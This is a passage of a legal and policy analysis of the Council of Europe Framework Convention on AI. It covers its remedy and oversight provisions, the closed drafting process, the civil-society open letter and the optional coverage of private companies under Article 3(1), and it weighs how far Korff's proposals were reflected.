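The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reprint the adopted Convention, which contains no ban on unexplainable systems. Article 14 requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI. A state must provide them only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in a way consistent with its legal system. For a European government, those obligations include Article 13 of the ECHR, so the Convention leaves Korff's question to the Strasbourg court.

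The second paragraph of Article 14 is more useful. It requires states to ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. The information must be "sufficient for the affected persons to contest" decisions that the system made or substantially informed. Those people must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

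The word "sufficient" could be read to give Korff much of what he wanted. A lawyer could argue that if nobody can explain an output, no information about it will ever be sufficient, so the state must not base the decision on it. A government would reply that it only has to give the person information where that is "appropriate", and that a description of the system plus a human review is enough to contest the result. The text supports either reading. This is more than Korff could have expected from a treaty without a ban, but much less than the rule he proposed.

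Under Article 15, people whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", in accordance with existing international and domestic law. States must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Council of Europe's published Explanatory Report explains that the phrase "adopt or maintain", which appears in many of the Convention's obligations, allows governments to rely on laws they already have, and that administrative measures can be enough. A government that considers its existing complaints procedure adequate may therefore leave it as it is.

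Article 16(4) requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Global Partners Digital (2024), a digital policy group, pointed out that states must make the assessment but need not ban anything, and warned that levels of protection could diverge. One country might prohibit unexplainable systems in criminal justice while its neighbour allowed police to use them, and both could comply with the Convention.

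The Convention also does not require the audits Korff described. Article 16 requires risk assessment, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing, and Article 26 requires national oversight bodies that act independently and have the necessary powers and expertise. These bodies could commission such audits, but the Convention gives outside scientists no right to see the data or the algorithms and does not oblige governments to publish error rates.

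International supervision is lighter still. Each state reports to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done to apply the treaty, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The Conference can discuss how to interpret the treaty and make recommendations. States that disagree are to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty has no court, so nobody outside government can bring an international complaint against a state under it.

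The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, was part of the EU delegation in the negotiations. Before the last session in March 2024, it warned that the draft "could prove to be a missed opportunity" to create a strong legal framework. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, described the provisions as "very general and abstract" and attributed this to the need to accommodate different legal systems.

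Stoyanova argued in 2025 that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker. The Convention has no fixed list of risk categories like the AI Act's, but in her view this reflects its higher level of abstraction and does not reduce states' obligations. She also expects its principles to influence how human rights law develops. Her argument is fair where judges can decide case by case what a general duty requires, as the Strasbourg court has done with the ECHR for decades. It is less persuasive for the Convention, which leaves interpretation mostly to the governments it binds.

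Judges may still apply the Convention indirectly. The registry of the European Court of Human Rights expects the treaty and its Explanatory Report to provide "important guidance" on what states owe people affected by AI. If a traveller brings a case under Article 13 of the ECHR, the court could use the treaty's requirement of "sufficient" information to decide what an effective remedy involves. That would help only people who can sue a Council of Europe state.

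## Private companies, closed negotiations and the response

The complaints about how the CAI worked came from civil-society groups with observer status in the committee. In the executive summary of his Opinion, Korff does not object to the procedure, although he had to rely on a restricted text, and neither does the open letter he signed in 2024. The complaints are still relevant to his critique because the closed meetings produced the clause on private companies, one of the two things the letter criticises.

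### The drafting group

In September 2022, a month before Korff finished the Opinion, the CAI gave the drafting to a group open only to potential parties to the treaty. Observers could still attend the plenary meetings. Several of them, including AlgorithmWatch, CINGO, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, to complain of "having been excluded". They asked to join the group, or at least to sit in. When the committee discussed the letter in January 2023, four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld its decision, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023).

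The United States reportedly proposed the closed group. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes the news site Euractiv, which reported that the United States wanted "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the committee had never formally agreed to the group, but that the secretariat had recorded the American proposal in the minutes as agreed. The official report treats the September decision as settled and does not mention the United States. Even if the committee had not agreed in September, it confirmed the arrangement in January, aware of the objections. The United States had no vote, so the governments that could vote share the responsibility.

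Schneider defended the arrangement by saying that civil society, academics and industry had already contributed extensively between 2019 and 2021, when an earlier committee did preparatory work for the treaty. He added that observers would stay involved through plenaries held before and after each drafting meeting. Within a few days of each drafting meeting, they would receive the proposed text with reasons for the changes, and they could comment and suggest wording until the next plenary. At the same January meeting, the committee admitted four more observers, including the European consumer organisation BEUC.

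There are respectable arguments for negotiating in private. The Council of Europe has long kept governments' positions in treaty talks confidential, and in the 1960s it rejected a proposal to publish them. Diplomats also find it easier to give up a position they have not defended in public. Critics replied, in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), that closed drafting was at odds with the committee's own terms of reference. Observers could comment on the drafts but, as reframe[Tech]'s *Three facts about the Council of Europe's international negotiations* (2024) points out, they could not see who had proposed which change. A campaigner in London who disliked a clause had no official way to find out whether the British government had proposed it.

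Observers did not get the promised access at the end of the talks. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), wrote that she too could attend only the plenaries, and that some of the final compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, reached the plenary "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate". The consultation therefore failed on the treaty's most disputed article, where observers most needed it.

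Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, stressed the importance of transparency at the January 2023 meeting, shortly before he retired. After the talks ended, he publicly agreed with those who were unhappy that the process had moved away from "the envisaged multistakeholder model".

Observers in the drafting group would probably not have changed the result, though, because governments already knew what civil society thought about companies and national security. Closed drafting probably harmed the wording, which nobody outside the group had time to test, more than it harmed the underlying compromise.

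### The open letter

The letter addresses the governments and the EU before the last round of negotiations. It relies on the December 2023 draft and refers to an upcoming final plenary in mid-March, which is consistent with a first release in January. Two versions show that it gained support over time. ARTICLE 19's undated *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* lists about 50 organisations and 12 individuals. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March, lists about 100 organisations and 29 individuals. Both list Korff as an emeritus professor of international law.

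The signatories wanted the treaty "to cover equally the public and private sectors" and urged negotiators "to unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". They warned that leaving companies out would give them a "blank check". Other academic signatories included Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin and Sandra Wachter of Oxford. The longer list also includes EUROMIL, the European organisation of military associations and trade unions. Soldiers have their own reasons to oppose a defence exemption, since armies could use AI to assess them.

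The letter is short and contains little legal argument. It does not mention unexplainable systems, independent audits or the Statute of the Council of Europe. Korff's signature therefore shows only that he supported its two demands. His reasons for the second are in the Opinion, which contains much less about the first.

The zero draft's article on scope covered AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out, although Statewatch described the draft as limited to the public sector. There was therefore little need in 2022 to demand that the treaty cover companies. The July 2023 draft was the first to drop direct regulation of companies.

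In 2022, Korff worried about companies mainly as suppliers to armies and security services. The defence exemption he quoted covered the "design, development and application" of AI systems, so it would have exempted a contractor building a targeting system as well as the army that ordered it. The changes he wanted in the AI Act would have bound these suppliers, including those whose military products also have civilian uses, and private entities that exchange data with national security agencies.

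The letter's demand on companies is much broader. It would cover a bank that scores borrowers or a shop that sorts job applications, neither of which has anything to do with security. The two views are consistent, but the Opinion's argument about military suppliers does not establish that a human rights treaty should regulate such businesses. That case depends instead on the principle, which Ævarsdóttir set out for the Assembly, that under the ECHR states must protect people from abuses by private actors as well as refrain from committing abuses themselves.

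### Article 3(1) and private companies

Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that a US-led effort to limit the treaty's obligations to public bodies brought the January talks to a stalemate, and that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign. According to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, the non-European states had no vote, but they had leverage because the treaty would have less power and reach without their signatures.

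Ævarsdóttir quotes a separate letter from campaigners to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. They proposed that if some provisions clashed with American law, the United States could take an exception for itself and let other countries keep the safeguards they were ready to accept. Ævarsdóttir preferred full coverage, but she could have accepted a similar compromise, a clause that covered companies by default and let a government exclude them by declaration, under strict conditions.

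The negotiators did leave the choice to each state, but without that default. Article 3(1) has two parts. The first requires each party to apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. A company that runs a benefits system for a ministry is therefore covered in every country that joins.

The second part covers all other private activity. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from it in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, the party must submit a declaration stating how it will do so. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's principles and its duties on remedies, risk assessment and oversight, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It may amend its declaration at any time. Either way, it may not use the clause to reduce its existing international human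 rights obligations.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, so women returning from maternity leave tend to rank near the bottom. A supermarket chain uses the software in two countries that have ratified the treaty. Country A has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies, and country B has chosen to take other appropriate measures instead.

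In country A, the government must have measures for assessing the risk of discrimination and for documenting a system that could significantly affect people's rights. A rejected applicant should be able to complain to an authority and, where appropriate, get enough information to contest the decision. The treaty imposes these duties on the government, which would normally have to pass them on to the supermarket through national law.

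Country B publishes a voluntary code for recruiters and points to its existing law on equal treatment. A rejected applicant can sue under that law, but the Convention gives her no claim to information about the ranking, so she may never learn that her career break counted against her. If country B's tax office hires the same company to sort applications for its own jobs, the Convention's full obligations apply because the company is acting for a public authority. A woman rejected by the software for a job at the tax office would therefore have more protection than one rejected by the same software for a job at a supermarket.

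Country B could instead pass a strict law on hiring software and call it an "other appropriate measure". Applicants there might then be better off than in country A, since many duties in Chapters II to VI are loosely worded. But the treaty does not require country B to go that far.

For this reason critics call the coverage of companies optional. Before the negotiators settled the text, Angela Müller spoke for the open letter in an interview with the website Democracy Technologies. She warned of a treaty that would supposedly regulate AI while private companies "can go on doing whatever they want". She added that tools for scanning CVs or checking credit are often technically simple but still affect people's lives. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions said after the final plenary that the differentiated approach left "an important protection gap", and Ævarsdóttir called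 the result "à la carte".

Defenders of the convention can answer that a government still has a binding duty whichever option it picks. The Explanatory Report says that addressing risks means more than "merely acknowledging those risks" and that governments must adopt or keep measures to deal with them. Each government also has to report on its measures for the private sector, so others can question one that has done little. But the Explanatory Report also accepts voluntary measures and says new legislation is not always necessary.

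A state that did nothing about private AI would break the treaty, but one that did very little would probably comply, or at least would be hard to prove in breach. "Optional" fairly describes the detailed obligations but is too strong for the clause as a whole. The gap is wider for the United States because it has no duty under the ECHR to protect people from private abuses. The US State Department welcomed the Convention as a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments", which leaves out companies.

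### The Assembly's appeal and the EU's choice

The Parliamentary Assembly also regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. In a draft opinion for the Assembly, Ævarsdóttir called on all Council of Europe member states to apply Chapters II to VI to companies when they ratify the convention.

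She proposed no amendment to Article 3(1), however, because she thought reopening the compromise was unrealistic. She hoped instead for later pressure through the declarations, the reports and the future Conference of the Parties. That was a sensible way to use a weak clause, but it depends on governments being willing to criticise each other, and on enough of them making the stronger declaration for the weaker one to be embarrassing.

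Signatories may wait until ratification to declare their choice, and only the EU has ratified so far. The European Commission attached a draft declaration to its June 2025 proposal, under which the EU would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that sell, put into service or use AI systems in the Union. The Assembly's committee wanted this option. The declaration would also cover the supermarket in the example if it is in the EU, but its wording would not cover a European company that sold the ranking software only in country B, outside the Union.

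The Commission would carry out the promise through the AI Act and other existing EU law. It argues that the Act already contains the Convention's main principles, along with rules on risk management, transparency, record-keeping and complaints. De Conca disagrees in *Retroactive Implementation*, published in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. She argues that the Act predates the Convention and is a product safety law, and that such laws should deal only with hazards that technical and procedural measures can control. She also objects to the Act's reliance on technical standards, its lack of rights for individuals and its scarce remedies.

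Most of this criticism is persuasive. A manufacturer can test whether a machine overheats, but whether a hiring tool treats women fairly also depends on how an employer uses it and what a rejected applicant can do about it. De Conca slightly overstates the criticism on individual rights, because Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so a rejected applicant could benefit. But an explanation falls short of an effective remedy, and she would have to seek compensation under other laws.

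The EU would apply the Convention to companies through the AI Act, but the adopted Act lacks two of Korff's main demands, his proposed ban on unexplainable systems and his proposed extension to military AI.

### Korff's place in the debate

In EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (July 2024), ECNL found three significant flaws in the treaty: states may exclude AI used to protect national security, the general principles do not include preserving health and the environment, and many duties are worded too imprecisely to enforce easily. ECNL promised to keep monitoring the follow-up work. The article does not mention Korff, the defence exemption, unexplainable systems or the coverage of companies.

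Other reactions were more favourable. The International Bar Association endorsed the Convention, as did Pascal Pichonnaz, president of the European Law Institute, and the AI researchers Virginia Dignum and Stuart Russell. Even Ævarsdóttir, who wanted many changes, welcomed it as the first global treaty on AI based on human rights. Supporting the treaty is compatible with agreeing with Korff about what it leaves out.

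Korff's name appears in ECNL's presentation of the Opinion and in the open letter's lists of signatories, but seldom elsewhere in the debate over the treaty, even where the reasoning is close to his. Ævarsdóttir, for example, argues that the Council of Europe's powers over national security are not limited, and points out that its modernised data protection treaty covers data processing for national security. Korff had used older treaties in much the same way to argue about defence. But any lawyer who knew those treaties could have made the same argument, so the resemblance is poor evidence of influence.

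Korff's ideas could plausibly have reached the negotiators through ECNL, which represented CINGO in the committee and could have used the Opinion there. This would be hard to establish, because the confidentiality that the observers complained about also hides whether any delegation took up his arguments. His view that the Statute does not require a defence exemption has not become standard in Brussels, where the Commission still described the exclusion in 2025 as "in line with the Statute of the Council of Europe".

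Korff's most distinctive proposal, a ban on AI systems whose output no one can explain, had even less visible success. Neither the open letter nor the Assembly committee's list of amendments asked for it. The Commissioner for Human Rights wanted clear criteria for banning unacceptable uses of AI, and Amnesty International wanted the treaty to rule out practices such as public facial recognition and predictive policing, but those bans would depend on what a system is used for.
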